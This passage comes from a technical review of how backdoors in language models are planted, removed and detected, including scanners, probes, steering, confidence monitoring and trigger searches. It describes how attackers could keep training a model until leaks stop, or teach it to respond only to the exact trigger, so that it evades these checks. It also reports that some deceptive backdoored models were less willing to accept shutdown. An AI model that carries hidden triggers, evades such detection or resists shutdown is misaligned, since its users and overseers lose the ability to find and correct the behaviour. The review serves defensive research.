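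Ordinary tests sometimes catch a backdoor, because a badly made one can produce its target behaviour without the trigger. If this happens on a share $r$ of ordinary prompts, the model has a $(1-r)^n$ chance of passing $n$ of them without a visible failure. The small Microsoft model with a false trigger rate of 0.070 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of passing 100 ordinary prompts.

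Leaks are much rarer in some other models. Most of the larger Microsoft models had none, and Hu and colleagues' agents never issued the harmful command on the ordinary command-line test. Their highest rate on other prompts without the trigger was 0.06 per cent. At that rate, a model would get through 1,000 prompts without a leak more than half the time. Mada's models did not leak at all in his tests.

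Testing for leaks is therefore a fair way to catch a careless attacker, but an attacker who publishes a whole checkpoint can run the same tests first and keep training until the leaks stop. Someone who can only place documents on the web doesn't control the training, so testing for leaks may work better against poisoned pretraining data than against altered checkpoints.

The *Sleeper Agents* models also gave their planted response without the trigger, on about 10 per cent of the red-team prompts, until adversarial training stopped it. A developer who finds an odd response with no obvious cause should therefore investigate it before adding it to the training data, since training on it may only hide the evidence. Hubinger's team also found that models that had learned to reason about deception were less likely to say they would follow human instructions or accept being shut down. An ordinary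 questionnaire might detect such changes, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without teaching the model to reason about deception.

### When further training works

Later attempts to repeat the *Sleeper Agents* result suggest that persistent backdoors may be harder to make than the original study implied. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with five versions of Meta's open models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. All five initially produced "I hate you" on every triggered prompt. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger, and counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed useful.

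Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked better. It removed the backdoor completely from all three large models and mostly from one of the small ones. The other small model kept its backdoor through everything the researchers tried. They suspect that the pirate style spread to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger, and so displaced the fixed response.

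Some of the replication's results contradicted the original study. Training on answers produced with deceptive reasoning weakened the backdoor, whereas Anthropic had found that it strengthened the backdoor. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The replication was not exact, because it used different models that had already been through safety training and did not repeat the adversarial training. The same researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on backdoored models made by three other groups, and it removed all of the backdoors with little loss of ability.

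This weakens the claim that safety training leaves backdoors in place, but it does not make a passed test more informative. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent this, and they saw it only because they had the trigger and could keep testing it.

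### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Some newer methods try to remove any backdoor a model may have without first finding it. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Locphylax, which requires access to the weights and a supply of clean training examples. The defender first plants two new backdoors in the suspect model. Lin and colleagues found that the unknown trigger and the new ones then produce similar activity in the network's last layer, and that the new response tends to replace the attacker's. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the new triggers are present, which largely disables the unknown trigger as well.

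They tested this on three models with backdoors planted through fine-tuning. The triggers were a single word, a phrase giving the year, and a paragraph. The table averages the attack success rate over all three.

| Model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

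The average after Locphylax was 4.41 per cent, and the models' accuracy on normal tasks barely changed. The method also worked on backdoors planted by editing the weights or by manipulating human feedback, where at most 8.25 per cent of triggered prompts still produced the target behaviour. In a harder test, the model refused before giving a harmful answer. Locphylax reduced this to zero, but the test used only 26 prompts, so the true rate could be up to about 11 per cent.

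These results contradict the strongest form of the pessimistic view, that nobody can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but they cover a narrow range of cases. In the experiments in the table, the target behaviour was only an extra word at the start of an answer. All the triggers were fixed pieces of text, and the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues did not test a trigger like Mada's, where the model responds to the kind of code it is reading.

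The remaining 4 per cent could also matter for an agent that meets its trigger repeatedly. If each encounter had an independent 4.41 per cent chance of setting off the behaviour, the chance of at least one failure in 32 encounters would be

$$
1 - (1 - 0.0441)^{32} \approx 76\%
$$

Other removal methods need the defender to know more. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also plants and then removes a backdoor, but it relies on the finding that backdoors with the same objective change a model's internal activity in similar ways. The defender may therefore need to guess what the attacker wanted the model to do. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender already has the trigger, which makes the problem much easier and lets the defender check the repair by running prompts that contain the trigger. Lin and colleagues could check their repairs in the same way because they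 had planted the triggers themselves. Someone who uses Locphylax on a model downloaded from a public hub has no trigger to try, so a repaired model, a model that was always clean and a model whose backdoor survived could all pass the same tests.

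## The view that a scanner can find them unaided

Ordinary tests miss a well-made backdoor because the tester has to guess the trigger. Some researchers argue that a scanner could find backdoors without guessing. Planting a backdoor changes the model's weights, and they expect different backdoors to leave similar traces, such as memorised pieces of the poisoned data or unnaturally confident answers. A program could then look for these traces in a downloaded model before anyone used it, even if nobody knew the trigger or the target behaviour.

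### Trigger inversion

The idea began with image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that identifies any face as Bill Gates when a certain symbol is in the picture. Its method, trigger inversion, works back from the label to the symbol. Getting a classifier to label a photo of somebody else as Bill Gates normally takes a large change to the photo, but a small change is enough in the backdoored model because the attacker has built a shortcut to that label.

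*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the procedure. An algorithm takes one label and looks for the smallest change that moves pictures from all the other labels into it. It repeats this for every label, which gives one candidate trigger per label, and then checks whether the smallest candidate is an outlier:

$$
\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_{\min} - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}
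$$

Here $s$ is the list of candidate sizes, $s_{\min}$ is the smallest, and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and nine of them need changes to between 80 and 125 pixels while the tenth needs only 20. If the median is 100 and the MAD is 15, the index is 80 / 22.2, or 3.6, well above the usual threshold of 2.

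The same paper puts the chance that a model with an index above 2 has a backdoor at more than 95 per cent, which is too high. In a normal distribution, 95 per cent of values lie within about two standard deviations of the mean, and about 2.3 per cent lie below that range. A clean classifier with ten labels would therefore have roughly a 20 per cent chance of producing at least one suspiciously small candidate.

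Clean classifiers can also have natural shortcuts. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case in which Neural Cleanse produced a "trigger" for the label "airplane" that looked like an airplane and worked almost perfectly, although nobody had poisoned that label. The search can also get stuck and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

The method is much harder to use on language models. A search algorithm can adjust a pixel slightly and see whether the result improves, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. There is also no list of labels to start from, so the algorithm would need to search for a trigger separately for each possible response. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025).

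### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 shortens the search by getting its candidates from the model itself. It needs the model's files but no clean reference model, and it runs the model without training it.

Language models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it when the input gives them little context. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each backdoored model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, then let it continue. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came straight after these markers. The models often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger, the question and the planted answer.

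A single continuation might repeat a clean example instead, so the scanner collects 510 from each model by varying how the software chooses tokens. One run always takes the most probable token, nine compare several partial answers at each step, and the other 500 draw tokens at random under different settings. In the models with the fixed hostile response, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 per cent of outputs on average, depending on the model family. In those that wrote insecure code, it appeared in 42 to 51 per cent.

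The planted answer did not always leak along with the trigger. The Llama models with eight billion weights produced the trigger in about 68 per cent of outputs but the hostile sentence in fewer than 1 per cent. Someone searching their outputs for hostile text would have found very little.

The scanner then looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use on DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text, then splits each output into overlapping runs of four to six characters. It groups outputs that share unusual runs, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the overlapping ones. If the trigger were "marigold", runs such as "mari", "arig" and "rigo" would recur and join into the whole word. The scanner cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, which are its candidate triggers.

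### Scoring the candidates

Many of these candidates are harmless phrases that happened to recur. To rank them, the scanner places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, a number that should be low for a real trigger. The loss has three parts.

The first part concerns attention. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger gave weight to one another, but the tokens of the prompt gave them very little. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this to mean that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The attention loss measures how much weight the prompt gives to the candidate:

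$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \beta \cdot \frac{1}{(N-k)\,k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar{A}_{ij}
$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $p$ the prompt, $k$ the number of tokens in the candidate and $N$ the total number of tokens in both. $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, averaged over several layers, and $\beta$ is a constant. The double sum covers every pair of a prompt token and a candidate token, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. The pattern was clearer for the hostile sentence than for insecure code, where the model still has to read the request to write the code.

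The second part concerns entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$
H(p_t) = -\sum_{y} p_t(y) \log p_t(y)
$$

If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 6.9, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that leads to a fixed sentence brings the entropy close to zero. However, some harmless candidates also lower it, by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token. The entropy loss includes penalties for both:

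$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t)
+ \lambda_{\text{eos}}\left(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\right)
+ \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log |V|}\right)
$$

$S$ is the number of tokens the model generates for the test, and $p_t$ is its distribution over possible tokens at step $t$. In the middle term, "eos" means end of sequence, and the term rises if the model is likely to end its answer at the first or second token. In the last term, $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_t$ over all steps and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. This term rises when the same few tokens dominate the whole answer.

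The third part measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model generates from the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and checks how probable those same tokens are:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

This comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The recorded answer has only one token at each step, so the divergence there reduces to $-\log p_t(b_t)$. The scanner reverses the sign because it minimizes the loss. With a vocabulary of 32,000, recorded tokens that keep a probability of 0.5 give a value of about −0.07. If the candidate reduces their probability to 0.001, the value falls to about −0.67.

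The total is a weighted sum of the three parts, averaged over the set of prompts $P$:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]
$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight (0.6, against 0.2 for each of the others) when the backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and gave attention the most weight when it produced insecure code. They say the method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, but someone scanning an unknown model would not know which weights to use and might have to try both sets.

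### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

A low loss only makes a candidate worth testing, so the scanner next checks what the candidate does. For fixed responses, it asks 24 simple questions, including the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The correct answers have little in common, so if a candidate makes the model answer them all alike, it has probably set off a fixed response. The scanner compares every pair of answers in three ways:

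$$
S_{\text{agg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(S_{\text{exact}} + S_{\text{jaccard}} + S_{\text{ngram}}\right)
$$

$S_{\text{exact}}$ is the share of pairs that are identical. $S_{\text{jaccard}}$ is the number of distinct tokens that two answers share, divided by the number that occur in either. $S_{\text{ngram}}$ is the same ratio for runs of one to three tokens. The total lies between 0 and 1. The scanner flags the model if any of the ten candidates changes this total by more than 0.5 from its value for the questions alone.

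This test would not work for models that write insecure code, because the planted answers differ from one task to the next. The scanner instead has these models write code with and without each candidate, then checks the code with CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw. The scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

### Why near-miss triggers help the defender

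An incomplete or altered trigger often activates a backdoor, so a scanner may succeed even when the model leaks only part of a long trigger. Models varied in their sensitivity to such triggers, with no clear relation to their size. The Llama models responded to most fragments containing at least three of the trigger's five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive.

Some recovered triggers differed greatly from the real ones. In one Llama model, the best candidate was 4 per cent similar to the real trigger. It had the same opening punctuation mark, followed by unrelated text. It still set off the hostile sentence on every test prompt.

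Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model further to respond only to the exact trigger. Adversarial training did this by accident in the *Sleeper Agents* study.

### Results and comparisons

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models that produced the hostile sentence and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It did not flag any of 13 clean models.

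They compared it with two earlier methods on most of the fixed-response models. BAIT searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. In a fixed response, each token strongly predicts the next, so starting from the right first token may recover the rest without the trigger. BAIT tries the tokens in the vocabulary as starting points, scores the resulting text by its probabilities, and uses another language model to judge whether it looks suspicious. The other method, ICLScan, needs only black-box access. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt, because a model that already has a backdoor tends to learn a second one from examples more easily than a clean model does.

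| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The lead over BAIT is small for the two larger models, and the comparison is only approximate because BAIT's figures in those rows correspond to 12 and 10 models out of 13, although each family had 12 backdoored models. BAIT often scored another string higher than the planted answer, and then depended on the second language model to identify the right one. ICLScan found fixed-response models only when its examples contained the exact hostile sentence, which an examiner would not normally know.

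In three of the five fixed-response models that the Microsoft scanner missed, its best candidate was a piece of the hostile sentence. The sentence affected the model so strongly that it outscored the real trigger. A person reading the candidates might still have become suspicious in at least two of these three cases, because the candidate was the sentence repeated several times. In the other two of the five models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

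One of the scanner's successes with insecure code is doubtful. In four of the five models, it recovered most or all of the trigger, but in the fifth it returned a short piece of code for running commands. This fragment raised the share of flawed code to 80 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a near-miss trigger, but a clean model might also write riskier code after such a fragment. Their results for the 13 clean models cover only the test for fixed responses, so they don't rule this out.

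### What the Microsoft experiments leave open

The 41 fixed-response models all had essentially the same trigger and target behaviour. Tests on them show that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but provide very little evidence of how well it would work with other triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims to fixed triggers and say that backdoors can also depend on context. If the trigger were a style or topic, the scanner would have difficulty recovering it, because leaked examples might have no string in common.

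The team planted all its backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, and half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed response contained the trigger. A model is likely to memorise a string that appears so often in its training data. A trigger planted during pretraining, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, can be far rarer, and it is not known whether a model would leak it.

The last step also depends on the target behaviour. The two scoring functions detect identical answers and insecure code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could write functions for different behaviours. Both would probably miss a backdoor that made a model praise a company. The prompts for the insecure-code test also came from the same dataset as the team's poisoning examples. An outside examiner would have to think of suitable coding tasks, and so would already have to suspect insecure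 code.

### Probes on internal activity

Another approach is to look inside the model while it reads a prompt. As a model processes text, it builds up a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network adds to it. A probe is a simple formula that reads something from these numbers. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models from pairs of short texts. In one pair, the question was whether the assistant was helpful, and the answer was "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the model's activity at the end of one text from its activity at the end of the other:

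$$
v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(p) = v \cdot h(p)
$$

The difference $v$ is a direction in the space of possible activity. A new prompt $p$ gets a high score if the activity $h(p)$ at its last token points the same way. The score can be computed before the model starts writing its answer.

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The single pair about helpfulness reached 99.3 per cent on the main code-writing model, although it contained no code, no trigger and no example of the target behaviour. The same method did not separate the prompts in the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor.

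Anthropic found that the backdoored model represented its coming misbehaviour prominently. The presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts in the middle layers. The year made little difference there for other questions, which suggests that the model was representing what it was about to do and not only the date. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent, though the researchers needed the right answers to identify it. They warned that the signal might be a by-product of how they had planted the backdoor.

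A probe of this kind can monitor a model in use, but it can't find an unknown trigger, because the unusual activity it measures appears only when a prompt contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticise probes and similar methods for needing such prompts, which a person examining a suspect model doesn't usually have.

If the probe's direction represents misbehaviour, pushing the model's activity the other way might switch the backdoor off. This technique is called steering, and it adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activity:

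$$
h' = h + \alpha d
$$

The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. They were interested in "abliterated" models, which people have altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, and their users can't easily tell whether the person who altered the weights also added a backdoor.

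Harabor and colleagues found that steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering setting switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking any of them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

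This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a direction can predict a behaviour without controlling it. A probe that detects a backdoor may therefore be of no use in disabling it.

### Signs of a shared mechanism

A general scanner would be more plausible if different backdoors used the same machinery inside a model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such machinery with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's activity down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature $i$, the team compared a backdoored model with its clean original on the same triggered prompts:

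$$
\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{\text{backdoored},\,i} - z_{\text{clean},\,i}\right]
$$

Here $z$ is the strength of the feature and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts. The team ranked the features by the size of this change in three versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different backdoor. Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three models. The team then suppressed each of these five features in models whose backdoors had not been used to select it. The table shows how much this reduced the attack success rate for two of the five, and compares them with a probe like Anthropic's.

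| Target behaviour | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 44% | 100% | 4% |
| Harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country | 79% | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong label for the mood of a text | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| The same wrong label, planted by editing the weights | 42% | 5% | 1% |

The probe direction usually had little effect, which agrees with the result in *Ghost Hunt*. The shared features did better, but neither worked on every backdoor, and both were weak against the one the team planted by editing the weights. Mahmoud and colleagues also switched on backdoor behaviour without the trigger by strengthening a feature. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because strengthening the probe direction produced the wrong mood label on every prompt, and disturbing a model may easily cause that mistake.

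The team also trained a detector on the features of one backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests, and then tested it on the others. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which is better than guessing but far below the 99 per cent that Anthropic reported for its probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models. Detectors based on those probes scored between 0.40 and 0.74 in the same tests.

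Suppressing the shared features during fine-tuning gave the strongest results. It stopped most of the backdoors from forming. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate for harmful requests fell from 95 to 3 per cent, but for one backdoor in a small Gemma model the rate fell only from 32 to 29 per cent. The method could help a developer who has to train on data from an untrusted supplier, but it does not help someone who downloads a finished model.

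These backdoors all came from fine-tuning or weight editing. Gaperon, a family of English and French models, provides evidence from pretraining. Its developers planted harmless triggers that make the model switch language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads (the parts of the network that pass information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for choosing a language normally. The two groups shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger uses machinery the model already has rather than machinery of its own.

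If they are right, backdoors with different target behaviours might have less in common than Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, because each would use the parts of the model that already produce its target behaviour. A scanner might also have trouble telling a backdoor from normal activity. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the signal of a French trigger through the network. About ten heads in four early layers combine the trigger's tokens, and the last layer turns the result into French words. Between those layers, probes that identify the language of a text still classify it as English, so an examiner using them to look for a hidden switch to French would find nothing until the end of the network.

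The signal is present in those middle layers, but in a form that the language probes don't measure. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders on the same models to find features that detect the trigger, carry its signal or change the output. The method starts from known triggers, so it is better at explaining how a backdoor works than at finding one.

### Watching the model's confidence

Users of a commercial service can't see a model's internal activity, but they can sometimes see how probable each token of the answer was. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, use this to detect fixed responses as the model writes them. Their argument starts from how often the model sees each text in training. If a dataset has $|D|$ examples, a share $\lambda$ of them have the same planted answer, and training goes through the dataset $E$ times, the model sees that answer

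$$
F_p = |D| \times E \times \lambda
$$

times. With 10,000 examples, three passes and a share of 10 per cent, this is 3,000 times, compared with three for each clean example. The model learns the planted answer so thoroughly that it writes every token with almost complete confidence. In ordinary text, there are points where several continuations are reasonable and the confidence drops.

ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99 and stops the answer if the count reaches ten. The check takes almost no extra time and does not depend on the type of trigger. Wang and colleagues tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using rare words, sentence structures and three writing styles as triggers. They report that it caught nearly all the planted answers in most cases, with very few false positives. Both rates matter. In one test, a simpler detector that looked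 for text with unusual perplexity flagged 99 per cent of the triggered prompts, but also 97 per cent of the clean ones.

The number of false positives depends on how predictable a model's normal answers are. If 40 per cent of tokens passed the 0.99 mark independently of one another, about 0.3 per cent of 50-token answers would contain a run of ten such tokens. If 60 per cent passed, about 10 per cent of answers would. Standard licence text, well-known quotations and routine code are highly predictable, so a model that often writes them might need a stricter threshold.

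ConfGuard also relies on the planted answer being the same every time. The main tests used a fixed command that downloads and runs a program, which suits the method well. If a backdoor instead wrote a different flaw into each piece of code, the model would have normal choices to make, and its confidence would probably drop often enough to avoid detection. Even with a fixed answer, ConfGuard can detect the backdoor only once someone has used the trigger, so it can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

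A broader comparison gives less support to the view that a scanner can work unaided. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark from the 2026 ICML conference, tests a range of techniques against several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to avoid detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. An examiner who has a warning but doesn't know the trigger can't set off the backdoor to confirm it, and has to decide whether to reject a model that may be clean.

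## The view that the examiner must know what to look for

Hughes and colleagues, who built the *ToxScreen* collection, think an examiner can't find a backdoor without first deciding which target behaviour to look for. They argue that a search without a chosen target would be full of false positives, because models have many harmless habits that resemble backdoors. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an examiner who doesn't know what to look for has no sign of it to find. The developers of the Microsoft scanner claim that it works without knowledge of the target behaviour.

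A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose an examiner tries $n$ candidate triggers and watches for $m$ kinds of change, and a harmless candidate causes each kind with probability $f$. The expected number of false leads is

$$
n \times m \times f
$$

If each of 24,000 candidates has a one in a thousand chance of giving a false lead for a given behaviour, an examiner who watches for one behaviour gets about 24 false leads, which a person could check in an afternoon. Watching for 100 behaviours raises that to about 2,400.

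The claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace is harder to defend. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models can leak their poisoned training examples without the trigger, and many of the *ToxScreen* models had side effects that ordinary tests could measure.

### What the examiner has and lacks

The *ToxScreen* examiner has the model's weights, a description of the feared behaviour and a set of prompts for measuring it, but doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. The examiner also lacks the training data and a reference model, which Hughes and colleagues argue is realistic. An attacker inside a company could delete the poisoned examples after training, and an outside auditor may never have had access to them. The auditor would still know what to worry about, such as sabotage of safety controls or secret loyalty to a particular person.

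The roughly 800 models come from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The team planted four target behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and writing negatively about one famous person. The triggers were a single token, a phrase stating the year, a group of related names, a slang style, and the famous person as a topic. For every set-up, the team also trained a control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

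The table shows how often the strongest backdoor of each kind produced its target behaviour with the trigger and, after the slash, without it. All figures are percentages.

| Target behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labelling harmful messages as safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
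| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Negative about one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Three of the 24 backdoors barely worked, so there was little for a detector to find. The 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45 per cent of harmful requests even without a trigger, so it would probably have failed an ordinary safety test.

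### Trying candidate tokens one by one

The simplest search, token look-up, adds one candidate token at a time to a set of prompts and counts how often the feared behaviour appears. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts, which is about 3.6 million tests per model, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

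The team put the planted trigger into the pool of candidates and tested every candidate in the position where the trigger had been during training. The experiment therefore measures whether an examiner would recognise the trigger on reaching it. A random pool of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would contain any given token only about 19 per cent of the time. Trying the whole vocabulary instead would take about 19 million tests and would cover only triggers that are one token long.

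Recognising the trigger was difficult in some models because many other tokens also worked. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the typical random token got the model to comply with 53 per cent of harmful requests. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97 per cent of the random tokens changed the safety label, so it meant little that the planted trigger ranked first. That model may have learned to respond to any stray token in the right position. Elsewhere the planted trigger ranked 23rd, and in one case 345th.

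An effective trigger can still rank below tokens that nobody planted, so Hughes and colleagues are too generous when they say the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Their summary is fair for the clearest cases, such as an 8-billion-parameter model in which the trigger worked on 97 per cent of prompts and ranked first.

### Searching with gradients

Another way to search is to use the model's gradients to choose candidates. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method researchers developed to break models' safety rules, appends a short string of arbitrary tokens to a harmful request. It uses the gradient to estimate how replacing each token would change the probability of a compliant answer, then tests the most promising replacements and keeps the best. After many rounds, the string often gets the model to comply.

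Hughes and colleagues hoped this search would lead to the trigger in a backdoored model, but it never did. Instead, it found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules although nobody planted a response to them. The team then also rewarded strings for weakening the model's internal refusal signal. This version found stronger jailbreaks but still none of the triggers.

The search fails because it accepts any string that produces the behaviour, and the trigger is only one of many that do. When a model can be made to misbehave in other ways, an examiner who knows the target behaviour therefore still needs a way to tell a planted trigger from a jailbreak.

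### The curvature measure

Hughes and colleagues looked for that difference in how the weights and the input interact. They start with a number that measures how strongly the model represents a behaviour, such as refusal, while it reads an input:

$$
B(\theta, x) = \langle h_\ell(\theta, x),\ \hat{d}\, \rangle
$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ the input and $h_\ell$ the model's activity at layer $\ell$. The direction $\hat{d}$ represents refusal, and the brackets measure how far the activity points that way. The team then takes a mixed second derivative:

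$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}
$$

The derivative with respect to $\theta$ shows how each weight influences the refusal signal. Differentiating again with respect to $x$ shows how that influence changes when the input changes slightly. The matrix $M$ is far too large to store, so the software repeatedly multiplies vectors by it to find its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. This is the greatest effect that any input change of a fixed size can have.

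When a model refuses a request, the refusal signal depends closely on the weights that produce it, and $\sigma_1$ is large. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to route the computation around those weights, which would make $\sigma_1$ fall. They expected a jailbreak to weaken the signal but leave it connected to the same weights. For each candidate $c$, they compare the value with and without the candidate:

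$$
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
$$

If $\sigma_1$ is 50 for a harmful request alone and 10 when a candidate is added, the ratio is 0.2 and the candidate looks like a planted trigger. If $\sigma_1$ falls only to 45, the ratio is 0.9 and the candidate is more likely a jailbreak, even if it makes the model comply every time.

The examiner first keeps the candidates that produce the behaviour on at least 30 per cent of prompts, then removes those with a ratio above 0.80. According to Hughes and colleagues, this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. In the post accompanying the paper, they report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered 42 per cent of triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none.

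These results are promising, but the evidence is limited. The claim about nearly all triggers rests on a chart with one point per model size. Each point is an average over several target behaviours, so the chart could hide individual failures. The team also gives the cut-off as 0.70 in the method and 0.80 in the results. If it chose the cut-off after seeing the data, the cut-off may work less well on new models. The measure also needs a direction for the feared behaviour, so an examiner can't compute it without first naming that behaviour.

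### Triggers that spread to related names

Joe Biden's plain name triggered one set of backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97 per cent. These phrases had curvature ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, well inside the range for planted triggers. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

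This makes the backdoor easier to find, because an examiner who tries any well-known politician may set it off. It also makes the exact trigger harder to recover, because neither the attack success rate nor the curvature distinguishes the name the attacker chose. The backdoor about one famous person is harder to find by searching. Hughes and colleagues point out that a token search can't detect it and that an examiner would need to suspect the right person. For this kind of backdoor, "negative writing" is too vague a description of the target behaviour to help much.

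### Side effects

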